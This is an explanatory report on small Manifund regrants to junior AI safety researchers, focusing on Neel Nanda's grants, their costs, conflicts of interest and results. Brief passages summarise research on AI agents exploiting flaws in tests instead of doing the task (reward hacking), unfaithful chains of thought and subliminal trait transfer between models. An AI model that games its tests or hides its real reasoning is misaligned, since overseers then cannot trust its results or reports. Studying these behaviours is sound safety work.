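# Small grants to junior AI safety researchers

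## What are these grants, and who gives them?

Small grants to junior AI safety researchers fund people with little or no independent research record to spend weeks or months working on how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The grants usually range from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars. Typical recipients are students, recent graduates and people changing career. The money comes from charities and private donors. Few donors can judge a technical proposal from a stranger, so some let a working researcher decide.

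Since 2023, Manifund, a US charity that runs a public website for grant proposals, has given experts budgets of donors' money to grant at their own discretion, subject to Manifund's approval. These experts are called regrantors, and the grants they make from these budgets are called regrants. One regrantor is Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has used part of his budget for small grants to early-career researchers. His choices are unusually easy to study because Manifund publishes the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons for each grant.

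### Nanda and his field

Nanda has received this kind of funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, once recommended a $70,000 grant for his independent research on interpretability.

He also mentors in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. To enter his part of it in the round that began in September 2025, applicants first spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task, according to the listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*. About 32 of them went on to five weeks of paid online work, and about eight of those went on to twelve weeks in Berkeley. Trainees there work in pairs on a paper and meet with him for an hour and a half a week, according to Nanda's post *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. Many then take an extension of three to twelve months. According to Manifund, he gets to know early-career researchers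 and finds grants through this mentoring. Some of his grants cover gaps in the programme, such as the weeks before a trainee's computing budget begins.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Individual neurons are poor units for such an explanation because many of them respond in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to spread each feature across many neurons. MATS summarises this hypothesis in presenting a paper that came out of its programme.

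A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to undo this mixing. It learns to represent the first network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the activity from that list. Researchers judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds the activity, how few features it needs, and whether a person can tell what each feature stands for. In 2024, when Nanda made his first regrants, researchers had great hopes for SAEs, and several of those grants went to improving them. His team has since largely moved on. Nanda answered "Basically" when Joshua Clymer asked him, in their fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, whether the team had given up on SAEs.

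Some of his other grants are for work on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. This reasoning is sometimes unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached the answer, so researchers cannot fully rely on it as a record of how the model works.

### From proposal to payment

A regrant begins with a donor, who can give to a general pool or choose particular regrantors and projects, an option that Manifund's *Ways to give* calls custom allocation. Manifund asks large donors for a further 5% towards its running costs. Manifund says each regrantor had a budget of at least $100,000 in 2025.

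Anyone may post a proposal on Manifund's website, and some regrants start there, but Manifund encourages regrantors to look for projects among their colleagues and acquaintances and to invite applications.

One of Nanda's first grants went to Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher. The two had already discussed the project before McGrath publicly requested $10,000 for computing in *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*. The plan was to find the best way to train sparse autoencoders and to release a set of trained ones. Manifund's form also required McGrath to describe his team's record, his other funding and the most likely ways the project could fail.

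Nanda gave $4,000 and posted his reasons under standard headings. He wrote that people were proposing new training methods with "wildly varying amounts of rigour", and that a careful comparison would help everyone who used them. His reservations were that his own team hoped to release SAEs at some point, so the project might duplicate their work, and that he knew little about McGrath's engineering skills. He admitted that he had not thought very hard about the sum because it was small. Another heading is for disclosing any romantic, professional, financial, housemate or family tie to the recipient. Nanda disclosed that he and McGrath had overlapped at DeepMind without working together, and that a collaborator on the project was a former trainee of his. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, approved the grant and was mildly surprised that McGrath had asked for no salary.

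Manifund describes this approval as a light check. It makes sure that a grant is lawful and fits Manifund's charitable status, and it may veto any grant for any reason, but it expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time. It is stricter when regrantors advise a project or are otherwise involved in it, and it generally does not let them pay their own salaries. After approving a grant, Manifund gets an agreement signed and transfers the money, in under a week if the grant is urgent. This paperwork matters because, as Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains, a donor who gives through a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which the donor recommends gifts) cannot easily pay an individual researcher, who would first have to find a registered charity to act as sponsor.

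The rules on conflicts of interest matter in Nanda's case because the junior researchers he knows best are the ones he has taught. In 2026 he paid two of his own MATS trainees for two months each, for work on a paper he had supervised. In the Manifund entry, *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*, he acknowledges an "obvious conflict of interest" but says that he makes no money from the grant and is choosier about whom he mentors than about whom he funds. This answer has some merit, since a place with him is scarcer than a few thousand dollars. But a supervisor has a stake in seeing the paper finished, and Manifund provided the only outside check.

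Funds that take applications involve more people in each decision than regranting does. The best known of them for small AI safety grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where several managers scored each proposal and the fund supported those with a high enough average. Like Manifund's regrantors, its managers mostly had other jobs in the field, but none of them could approve a grant alone. One manager explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund had relied on such people's judgement by design. The LTFF closed in August 2026. EA Funds, its parent organisation, reported that it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 a grant, and has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund run by a full-time team. Anyone may apply to the new fund at any time, and EA Funds expects some of its best grants to be ones it would not have known to ask for,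 which a regrantor who relies on personal acquaintance will tend to miss.

Speed no longer sets regranting apart. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes grants of up to $20,000 through an application that takes fifteen minutes, and it decides in five days on average. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million by the start of November, an average of about $7,200 each. Manifund is also not the only funder that gives experts their own budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, has around 40 people who can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund differs from these funders in that one named person decides on a grant and has to give reasons in public.

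### How large the grants are, and what they buy

By July 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, for a total of $5.1 million and a mean of about $15,400 per grant, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund's index of the 2025 cycle, which ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million, with a mean of about $13,600 and a median of about $6,500. (Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, so the mean and median are approximate.) Manifund says its regrants range from $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants, 86 fall in that range, 54 are smaller, and six are larger. Those six account for about a third of the money. For comparison, Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million to AI safety and related work in 2025.

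The median grant of $6,500 would pay a junior independent researcher for a little over three weeks at the going rate, which Chen has put at around $100,000 a year. Nanda's two trainees received a total of $19,200 for four person-months, or $4,800 a month. At that rate, the median grant would last about six weeks.

The grants also cover expenses other than pay. Aria Wong, another of Nanda's trainees, asked in *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* for $7,909 to cover the costs of renting processors and using a commercial language model. She had incurred these costs in November and December 2025, before her MATS computing budget began, and Nanda repaid nearly all of them some months later through a retroactive grant. Another regrantor gave $900 so that a student could present interpretability work at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

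### Where Nanda's money went

In November 2026, Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page listed 44 outgoing entries totaling $587,394, with $69,225 still to spend. The entries have titles and amounts but no categories, so the sorting below is based mainly on the titles, supplemented by the proposals where a title is vague.

| Group | Entries | Total | Share of money | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects by individuals or small teams | 15 | $176,547 | 30% | SAE research ($55,000), subliminal learning ($19,200), modelling of language-model abilities ($18,500) |
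| Organisations, their programmes and shared software | 8 | $319,503 | 54% | Forethought ($200,000), Asterisk blogging fellowship ($60,000), Inspect Evals ($19,703) |
| Other | 21 | $91,344 | 16% | Philanthropic advising ($50,000 in two payments) |

Nine of the 21 entries under "other" are token gifts of $50 or $100. Without them, research projects are the largest group by number, with 15 of the remaining 35 grants and a median size of $7,900. But they account for a minority of the spending, mainly because one grant, to Forethought, was larger than all 15 combined. Forethought studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, and Nanda had asked it to apply.

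A few grants could be classified differently. Three are under "other": "Systems that 'give a damn'" ($10,500) and "Seer" ($719), because their titles don't make clear what they are, and the *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* ($8,000), because it surveys other people's research. Three grants for shared software, worth $39,503, are listed with the organisations because they fund the maintenance of tools for many users, although individuals may well do much of the work. Counting all six as research projects would raise that group's share to 40%.

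The total may also be a little too high. In the summer of 2026, Nanda's budget received two payments, of $18,500 and $10,500, that exactly match the amounts of two of his earlier grants, one for modelling language-model abilities and the other for "Systems that 'give a damn'". The payments look like refunds, though the ledger doesn't include a reason for them. If they are refunds, his net spending was about $558,000, of which about $158,000 went to the research projects.

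Some research grants go to people who are not junior, as McGrath's did. The clearest cases of grants to junior researchers are the four that went to current or recent MATS trainees. They include the payments to Wong and to the two trainees on the subliminal learning paper, and $16,047 for computing for a team of four. The largest by far, $55,000 for SAE research, went to Glen Taggart, who had finished Nanda's training about six months earlier and did not have, in Nanda's words, "much of a research track record". Taggart's proposal budgeted $9,000 a month for salary and $2,000 for computing, and Nanda paid for five months, saying that he wanted to see results before recommending anything longer. The four grants total $98,147, about a sixth of everything Nanda has given through Manifund. Some of the other eleven recipients were probably junior too, so the total for junior researchers is between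 $98,147 and the $176,547 given to the whole group.

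## Is a small grant worth making if success is unlikely and choosing takes time?

The case for small grants to untried researchers rests on expected value. A success is worth many times what a grant costs, and the grant makes success more likely. Even a failure helps the funder decide whether to back the same person again. If these premises hold, the grants can be worth making overall even if most of them fail.

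Nanda made a more modest argument when he explained his grant to Taggart on Manifund. He wrote that it is "good to give promising, inexperienced researchers a chance to prove themselves" and that he wanted to see results before recommending a larger or longer grant. He gave no odds of success. The probabilities and dollar values in the worked examples below are illustrations.

### How likely must success be?

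A grant breaks even when its expected benefit equals its full cost. The full cost includes the evaluation cost, which is the time, valued in money, that funders and applicants spend on the decision. On the benefit side only the counterfactual share counts, meaning the part of the result that would not have happened without the grant. This gives:

break-even probability = (grant + evaluation cost) ÷ (counterfactual share × value of success)

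Suppose that a $10,000 grant could lead to a result worth $200,000, and that the counterfactual share is 0.3 because the researcher might well have found other money. A success then adds $60,000, so before counting the cost of evaluation, the grant breaks even at a one-in-six chance of success. The same is true if the grant and the value of the result are both five times smaller. But each dollar spent on evaluation raises the break-even probability five times as much for the smaller grant.

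| | No evaluation cost | $400 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 grant, $200,000 success | 16.7% | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| $2,000 grant, $40,000 success | 16.7% | 20% | 50% |

When evaluation takes the same time regardless of a grant's size, that time counts most against the smallest grants. Leaving out token gifts, eight of the 35 grants on Nanda's Manifund page are for $2,000 or less.

The example assumes that a smaller grant produces a proportionately smaller success, which need not be true. If a researcher needs only $2,000 of computing to reach the $200,000 result, the grant breaks even at 10% after $4,000 of evaluation. Size alone is a poor reason to refuse a grant. In its early years the LTFF would not consider requests below $10,000, and one of its managers put the administrative cost at roughly $2,000 per grant. A critic answered that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth $50,000, in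 which case the fund should pay the $2,000 and make the grant.

### What the premises leave out

The value of a success is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) includes fund managers' answers to a question from the public about how a researcher's labour compares with donations made in 2028. One manager offered a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million. Another started from the cost of the marginal researcher, the last one worth funding, at about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that every year forever is equivalent to paying $1 million at once, or $1.6 million five years later. This manager settled on $1–2 million for such a researcher, thought a decent number of people were worth ten times as much, and did not rule out a hundred times for a few.

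The calculation is somewhat circular, because it values the marginal researcher at what funders pay and so assumes that they are right to pay it. The same manager made a point that matters more for junior researchers. When a grant goes to someone with weak credentials, most of the expected benefit comes from the chance that the person turns out to be surprisingly good, and little comes from the work the grant pays for. If a success means discovering a researcher worth $1 million, the $10,000 grant in the example breaks even at a 3.3% chance of success, before accounting for evaluation. But such researchers are much rarer than decent papers.

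Manifund argues from its own record that the rare successes are large enough to justify the failures. In 2023 four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that later merged with another, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant like an early stake in a company and values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. This is hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures because it expects a few large successes to outweigh them. The valuation is weak evidence, because it measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, not how much good Timaeus did or Manifund's part in it. Timaeus was also a new organisation with several backers, which is a different bet from a few thousand dollars for a student.

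The counterfactual share varies widely from one grant to the next. Joel Becker, an early Manifund regrantor, described his first eight grants in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. Three of the recipients asked for money only because of him. One was Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, whom Becker paid to do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. Becker also held back from funding some projects he liked because he thought better-placed funders could judge them more easily, and those funders did pay for them. If Becker had paid first, the counterfactual share would have been close to zero, however well the projects went.

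The work also costs more than the grant itself. Chen, commenting on Taggart's proposal, expected that most junior independent researchers could easily earn about $190,000 a year in an entry-level job at Google, compared with a going rate of around $100,000 for grants. By that estimate, a researcher who takes a grant gives up about $90,000. Research can also do harm. Nanda gave $6,000 to a project on detecting false statements by language models, but acknowledged on Manifund that the work is "slightly accelerationist", meaning that it may speed up AI development, because more accurate models are more profitable. He funded it partly because he likes work that shows how the pursuit of profit can reward safety. A funder who took the opposite view would value the project's success less.

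### What a trial grant teaches

The argument changes if a small grant is a test before a larger one. Suppose a funder is considering a $100,000 grant to an unknown researcher. There is a 20% chance that the researcher is good, in which case the grant will produce $300,000 worth of work that wouldn't have happened without it. Otherwise the work will be worth nothing. Paying the $100,000 straight away loses $40,000 on average, because a 20% chance of $300,000 is worth $60,000.

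Suppose instead that the funder first pays $10,000 for a trial that identifies good researchers perfectly. In one case out of five, the funder then makes the large grant and gains $200,000, for an average of $40,000 per trial. Subtracting the trial's cost leaves an expected gain of $30,000, so a trial can be worth paying for even if it produces no useful research.

Real trials are sometimes wrong. If this one passes 80% of good researchers and 10% of the others, the funder makes the large grant 24% of the time. On average, these grants cost $24,000 and produce work worth $48,000. The expected gain falls to $14,000. It reaches zero if the trial passes 27.5% of the others. That error rate is easy to imagine when the evidence is a few weeks of work on a project that may fail through bad luck.

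The gain also depends on whether someone can fund the next stage. Nanda's remaining budget would not cover the large grant in the example, so another funder often has to learn what the small grant showed. Publishing the reasons for a grant helps with this. Becker was the first donor to nearly all of his grantees, and most of them later received significant funding from others. He sometimes gave small sums to signal interest. But he also noticed other regrantors deferring to his reasoning, which saves them time but leads them to repeat his mistakes.

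### The cost of choosing

The clearest figure for a regrantor comes from Becker, who estimated that his eight grants, worth about $51,000, would have taken him 59 hours (range 42 to 85) without the extra time he spent on them for fun. At an assumed $100 an hour, the little over seven hours per grant adds about $740, or 12%, to the cost of an average $6,400 grant.

The LTFF's figures suggest a longer process. One manager told Zhang's questioners that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, or 12 hours per grant if a working year is 2,000 hours. Those 12 hours include time spent on applications the fund rejected. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263, which is more than two rejections for every grant. At $100 an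 hour, 12 hours come to $1,200, which is 3.5% of the fund's average grant in that year and 60% of a $2,000 grant. This estimate excludes the applicants' time.

In 2009, two critics of science funding calculated that preparing an application to Canada's science council and having it rejected by peer reviewers cost 40,000 Canadian dollars, more than the average grant of 30,000. They concluded that the council could fund every qualified researcher for the same money. A reply in the same journal found that they had overstated the cost of review relative to the grant by a factor of 26, and put the true cost below 5%. Evaluation is a serious expense for very small grants, but there is no good reason to think that it generally uses up the grant money.

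Time spent choosing can also lead to better grants. An early LTFF manager estimated that when the fund knew an applicant only from the application, it needed to spend at least five more hours, and often ten, on interviews and references. Without these checks, the manager expected the average grant to do more harm than good. If that is right, a funder can't make the smallest grants worthwhile simply by skipping the checks. For the $10,000 grant in the first example, ten hours of checks at $100 an hour are worthwhile if they lead the funder to choose a grant whose chance of success is at least 1.7 percentage points higher. For the $2,000 grant, the improvement has to be at least 8.3 points.

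### Choosing more cheaply

One way to save time is to estimate the size of a small grant roughly. When Nanda gave McGrath $4,000, he admitted that he had not thought very hard about how much computing the project would need. He had thought about the project and the people, praising two of McGrath's earlier papers, and he offered more money if the grant ran out. Saving effort on the estimate was sensible because a wrong guess would have cost at most a few thousand dollars. But McGrath was an experienced researcher whose published work Nanda could judge quickly. A junior researcher has little published work, so the funder has to learn about the person in some other way.

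A mentor has already spent time assessing a trainee. In 2024 Nanda gave $2,000 to Rob Krzyzanowski, a former trainee, to build a dataset of unfaithful chains of thought. In a one-paragraph justification on Manifund, he wrote that the subject was important, the sum was reasonable, and he had mentored Krzyzanowski and thought him competent. Nanda had formed that judgment over months of supervision undertaken for another purpose, so deciding on the grant took almost no extra time. Supervision also provides better evidence than an interview can. The early LTFF manager similarly thought that a few hours of working on a problem with a colleague revealed more than questioning an applicant who was trying to impress.

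Manifund has also tried to automate part of grant evaluation. Its tool Manival searches the web for evidence on each of a funder's criteria, such as the applicants' expertise or the plausibility of their plan, then scores each criterion and explains the score. A language model combines the results into an overall assessment. Users can write their own criteria or have the tool imitate a particular grantmaker. Manifund built the first version in a couple of weeks and expected it to be useful mainly for finding projects that deserved a closer look.

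An early user tried Manival on an applicant they knew and found that it had deducted points for missing information about the team, even though plenty was available. Better models should make fewer such errors, but there is little information online about junior researchers, so even a perfect search would find little to distinguish a promising beginner from a poor one. Automation can save time on checking a junior applicant's plan, but most of the uncertainty about the person remains.

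### Funding people one knows

Knowing the applicants can make choosing faster, but it also creates conflicts of interest. Nanda expected to be somewhat involved in Krzyzanowski's project and to co-author the paper on false statements, whose two researchers he had supervised before. He disclosed this in both cases and gave much the same answer as for the subliminal learning paper, that he has a higher bar for spending time on a project than for funding it.

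This works only if he gives the project a lot of time. He called himself a "very hands off" supervisor of the false-statements project, and said that a colleague, Arthur Conmy, was doing most of the supervision on the other. Giving an occasional hour is a much lower bar than committing to time every week. The answer also addresses the quality of the work but not how much of it depends on the grant, and a good project can be a poor use of money if it would have gone ahead anyway. The two researchers on false statements had received four months of funding from the LTFF in 2024, and $1,200 of what they requested from Manifund was to repay costs they had already paid themselves.

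Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who helps run MATS, has handled a conflict of interest differently. He explained on Manifund that he had funded only part of a project to leave room for other donors. This is a better safeguard because someone without his ties has to be persuaded before the project is fully funded, but it requires two people to evaluate the same grant. For a $2,000 grant, preventing bias may not justify the time a second evaluation takes, and disclosure is probably the most one can reasonably ask. A second opinion on Taggart's $55,000 would have taken little time relative to the amount.

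A shortage of evaluation time also hurts applicants whom no funder knows. A former LTFF manager, commenting on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that managers had so little time that they relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions. Known applicants were much more likely to get money, and the fund tended to miss promising people from outside effective altruism, the charitable movement to which it belonged. Anyone could apply, but by a rough count of about 200 applications, 50–60% of applicants had heard of the fund through that movement and a further 10–15% through training programmes such as MATS. Unknown applicants take longer to evaluate, but they may have fewer other funders to turn to, and a higher counterfactual share can easily outweigh ten hours of checking.

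Manifund defended regranting in 2026 by arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker sees only part of the field, and many people have specialised knowledge or contacts that let them notice a few good opportunities. Becker's account supports this reasoning but suggests that the advantage can run out well before $100,000. He felt strongly diminishing returns after about $10,000. His grant to Long was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. He thought his later grants were still worth making, but wrote that donors were by then betting on his taste rather than his private information. Nanda's advantage may last longer, because each new intake of trainees gives him more people he knows well and other funders don't.

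Leo Gao, an AI lab employee, runs a programme similar to regranting, but applicants don't need to know him. He gives microgrants of exactly $10,000, with Manifund handling the payments, and anyone can apply at any time. Because the sum is fixed, he doesn't have to decide how much to give. Gao asks for ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund and says that he is "ruling thinkers in not out", which means judging people by their best ideas and forgiving the bad ones. By July 2026, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he had made ten grants, mostly for technical work on AI safety. He awarded this first $100,000 largely on the strength of ideas, and the results will be a useful comparison with what Nanda's trainees have done with their funding.

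## Can a junior researcher do good work alone?

A grant pays for a researcher's time, but it doesn't supply a supervisor, colleagues, deadlines or a lasting job. Two regrantors on Manifund raised this objection to grants they made anyway. In explaining his grant to Taggart, Nanda wrote that he was wary of independent research, especially by junior people, because they may lack structure, accountability, motivation, feedback and stability.

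A beginner may choose a poor question or take months to learn that an approach has failed. Someone working alone may also lose motivation or repeat what others have already done, and the income stops when the grant does. These problems need different remedies. A mentor can help a researcher choose a question but usually can't offer a salary, while a shared office may keep people working without helping them notice that they are on the wrong track.

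### What Taggart had done alone

Taggart had done good work alone before the grant. In April 2024 he published *ProLU*, a new way to determine whether a feature in a sparse autoencoder is active. Training normally penalises feature activity so that most features stay off, but the penalty also makes the active features too weak.

The usual cutoff has a similar fault. The SAE adds a number called a bias, often negative, to each feature's signal and sets any negative result to zero. With a bias of −1, a weak signal of 0.8 disappears, as intended, but a strong signal of 3 shrinks to 2. ProLU uses the bias only to decide whether the signal passes, so the 0.8 still disappears and the 3 remains 3. With this change, the usual calculation of how to adjust the bias during training gives zero, so Taggart had to devise a substitute.

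Nanda was impressed by the idea and by the testing. Taggart had trained SAEs on several models, at several places within them, and compared how accurately each method rebuilt the network's activity for a given number of active features. Because ProLU got better results, he had also put it ahead of ideas that interested him more. Nanda found the write-up rough but thought it had been rushed.

Two other groups had come up with much the same idea. That spring, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) presented a DeepMind method that corrects the same weakness by separating the decision to activate a feature from the estimate of its strength. Nanda, one of the eight authors, thought the overlap had reduced ProLU's impact. Then an author of a ten-year-old paper pointed out that the paper had used a very similar cutoff. Taggart apologised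 in a forum comment for not searching the literature thoroughly. He concluded that his contribution was to give each feature a threshold that the SAE could learn. A well-read colleague might have caught the older paper, but avoiding the overlap with DeepMind would have required someone who knew of its unpublished work.

Duplicated work can still be useful. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared ProLU, DeepMind's method and others. It found that these methods improved significantly on standard SAEs, although TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, did best. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still included ProLU among the main variants. So one person with limited computing power took only a few months to produce a method that a leading lab considered worth testing. However, he had recently completed Nanda's training, so this is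 evidence about working alone after good teaching.

### How the funded project stalled

With the grant, Taggart planned to build software with interchangeable parts so that he could test many SAE designs easily. He would start with published methods and then try more speculative ones. If a design did much better on the standard measures, he would check whether a person could understand its features and write up the results. His salary for the five months was equivalent to $108,000 a year, close to the going rate.

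Nanda thought that this kind of research was much easier inside a lab, with its computing power and engineers. He also worried that the grant might produce several half-finished lines of work and no clear conclusions. He was reassured that Taggart reported no trouble organising himself, had a strong incentive to produce something he could show to employers, and did not seem to plan on staying independent. He encouraged Taggart to find collaborators and ideally a mentor, but did not make either a condition of the grant.

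Around the end of 2024, Taggart wrote in an update that he had exciting early results and that his software made experiments quick to run, but that burnout had then interrupted the work. The burnout surprised him because he had been enjoying himself. He took time off and consulted for a startup, and personal difficulties slowed his return to research. He planned to extend the grant's end date by the time he had been away. He has posted no later update on the grant's page, and in June 2026 his profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, still listed *ProLU* as his only post. The grant therefore has no visible research output, though some of the unpublished work may have been useful to him or to the startup.

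One case cannot show that isolation was the cause, since people in labs burn out too and personal difficulties can interrupt any job. But Taggart seems to have missed having structure. He wrote that while he was struggling, it was "easier to work for someone else than to self-generate direction". The case also shows that a funder can learn little by asking about motivation in advance, since Taggart himself had not expected to burn out. Regular calls would have been more informative, because by the time he apologised for his overdue update, the work had been faltering for months.

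The choice of problem is harder to judge. Nanda's team later largely moved on from SAEs, so even a finished project might have lost much of its value. A mentor probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the obvious mentor was Nanda, who was enthusiastic about SAEs at the time. A better reason to question the choice is that Anthropic and DeepMind already had people working on the same problem with far more computing power. *Some advice on independent research*, an older forum post, recommends independence for people whose research agenda no existing organisation is pursuing, and gives Nanda as an example. It also recommends stints of less than a year for master's and doctoral students, who usually have some research skills already. Taggart's project was short enough, but a lone researcher was especially likely to be overtaken on this problem.

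### Thaman's route to a paper of his own

The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch also doubted that junior researchers should work alone, but he expected the arrangement to be temporary. Around the end of 2023 he gave $8,500 to Kunvar Thaman, a former cybersecurity engineer who had been paying for his own interpretability research. Thaman had asked Manifund's donors for $15,000, mainly for computing, in *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*. He wanted to trace how simple features combine to produce complex behaviour by switching off features in one layer of a language model and seeing which features changed in the next.

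Abramovitch wrote that independent work without mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record", but he expected the grant to get Thaman into MATS or a similar programme. He funded it mainly because he knew from many conversations that Thaman was very smart, and he doubted that other funders would see this. According to his Manifund profile, Abramovitch runs a cryptocurrency fund and was previously a professional poker player and a chemist, so he was not an obvious person to supervise interpretability research.

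There is little public record of the funded project. Thaman's page for the grant had no progress report by December 2025. In a forum comment, Thaman reported that small sparse autoencoders often, but not always, contain features very similar to those of larger ones, and promised a post on the subject.

He did find collaborators: *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) lists him as one of seven authors at Apart Research, an AI safety research group. The team wrote new questions to match a public test of truthfulness, checked that neither people nor software could tell the two sets apart, and found that some language models scored up to 16 percentage points lower on the new set. The computing cost less than $1,000, but the project depended mainly on many hours of human work, which is difficult for one person to supply.

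By 2026 he was also publishing alone. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists him as an "Independent Researcher", and ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it. The paper measures how often AI agents exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The rate ranged from zero to 13.9% across 13 models, and making the tests more secure cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8%. Thaman estimates that each run cost $5 to $50, so the main experiments, with about 1,000 runs, would have cost $5,000 to $50,000. This suggests that a lone researcher in this area may need much more than $8,500.

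The paper has inconsistencies that a co-author might have caught. It describes fewer than 100 observations per model in each family of tasks, so a single exploit should produce a rate above 1%, yet it reports rates as low as 0.3%. It also lists two different kinds of exploit as the second most common. Papers with many authors contain such mistakes too, and the conference's reviewers evidently missed these or let them pass. Even so, a junior researcher who works alone has fewer chances to find mistakes before publication.

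Thaman's later career is better evidence for Abramovitch's judgement of him than for the value of the project. Neither paper is about the research the grant paid for, and he might have written both without the grant.

### Mentors, colleagues and the next job

A named mentor is the most direct remedy for poorly chosen questions and slow feedback. The mentor need not spend much time. At an assumed $100 an hour, an hour a week for five months costs about $2,200, or 4% of Taggart's grant. There are too few people who know the subject and are willing to commit that hour. A funder could reasonably make part of a large grant conditional on finding a mentor. For a grant of a few thousand dollars, it is easier to fund someone who already has one, as Nanda did with the unfaithful-reasoning project that fed into *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025).

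Some research needs less supervision because its experiments give quick feedback. In his guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda is optimistic about learning the field alone, since many experiments are fast and need only modest computing power. He recommends spending no more than a month on the basics, then doing projects of one to five days, and then longer ones in stretches of a week or two. This limits the time lost to a bad idea. But quick results do not always answer the important question. Taggart could immediately measure whether a new SAE reconstructed a network's activity more accurately, but he acknowledged in his proposal that its features might be impossible to interpret.

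Beginners also lose time when writing up their results. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline* (2026), an independent researcher describes working with one collaborator on a first AI security paper, which a workshop accepted. They spent two weeks convincing themselves that the idea was feasible, four months building the system and collecting results, and another four months writing it up, which included what the researcher calls "strategic mistakes". The account is favourable on the whole, because reviewers and other researchers thought the contribution had value. But a small grant may cover little of such a project, since a median regrant would last one of Nanda's trainees six weeks, less than a fifth of the time this paper took.

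Collaborators can share the work and notice when someone is stuck. One team, funded to develop statistical methods for clinical trials, moved into AI safety together after GPT-4 came out. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a collection of reports from people funded through the blog Astral Codex Ten, a member says that the team published interpretability research and that two of them then worked at Anthropic, before one returned to open research. They were independent of any large organisation but not working alone, and they had already built software and written a paper together.

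A shared office is a weaker remedy. When Taggart posted his update, Chen told him that Manifund was about to open a coworking space in San Francisco and suggested he might enjoy working there. Company and routine can help with motivation, and someone at the next desk may know of a paper the researcher has missed. But an office helps only people who live nearby, and the others working there may know nothing about the researcher's problem. It would also have been more useful to Taggart at the start of the grant than after his work had stalled.

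Grantees need a next step because their income is unstable, so short grants that lead into a programme or a job are attractive. Commenters on Nanda's guide recommend several alternatives to MATS, including PIBBSS, Pivotal and LASR Labs, but places on these programmes are also temporary. People who run such programmes projected 2,000 to 2,500 research places for 2026, while an incomplete count in 2025 found only about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Many trainees will have to find work elsewhere or apply for another grant.

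### What the researcher gives up

The grantee bears much of this risk. Chen estimates that a junior independent researcher gives up about $7,500 a month compared with an entry-level job at Google. Taggart's salary was slightly above the going rate, so he would have given up about $34,000 over five months. Adding that to the $55,000 grant raises both the full cost and the break-even probability by 62%.

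That is probably too pessimistic. Anyone who could not get such a job would give up less. Researchers also choose this work, presumably because they value the freedom, the experience or the good they hope to do. A successful project can lead to a better job later, but if the project fails, they may have neither the savings from a year in industry nor a paper to show an employer. Taggart's consulting suggests that interpretability skills can be marketable even without a finished paper.

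Short grants limit the total income a researcher gives up, but they can pay less per month. Nanda funded two trainees for two months, and each received about $11,000 a month less than the Google job would pay. But they were finishing a paper with a co-author and a supervisor, so they were more likely to have finished work to show for the lost income.

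## What have the grants produced?

At least seven of Nanda's 15 research grants were for studies that have been published, including the paper that the two trainees were finishing when he paid them. A published study doesn't show what a grant achieved, because the researchers might have done the same work without it. In two of the seven cases, the researchers did most or all of the work before they received the money.

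### Paying for finished work

The two trainees' paper came out in June 2026 and is about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In a typical demonstration, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student" copy of the original model on the lists, and the student starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

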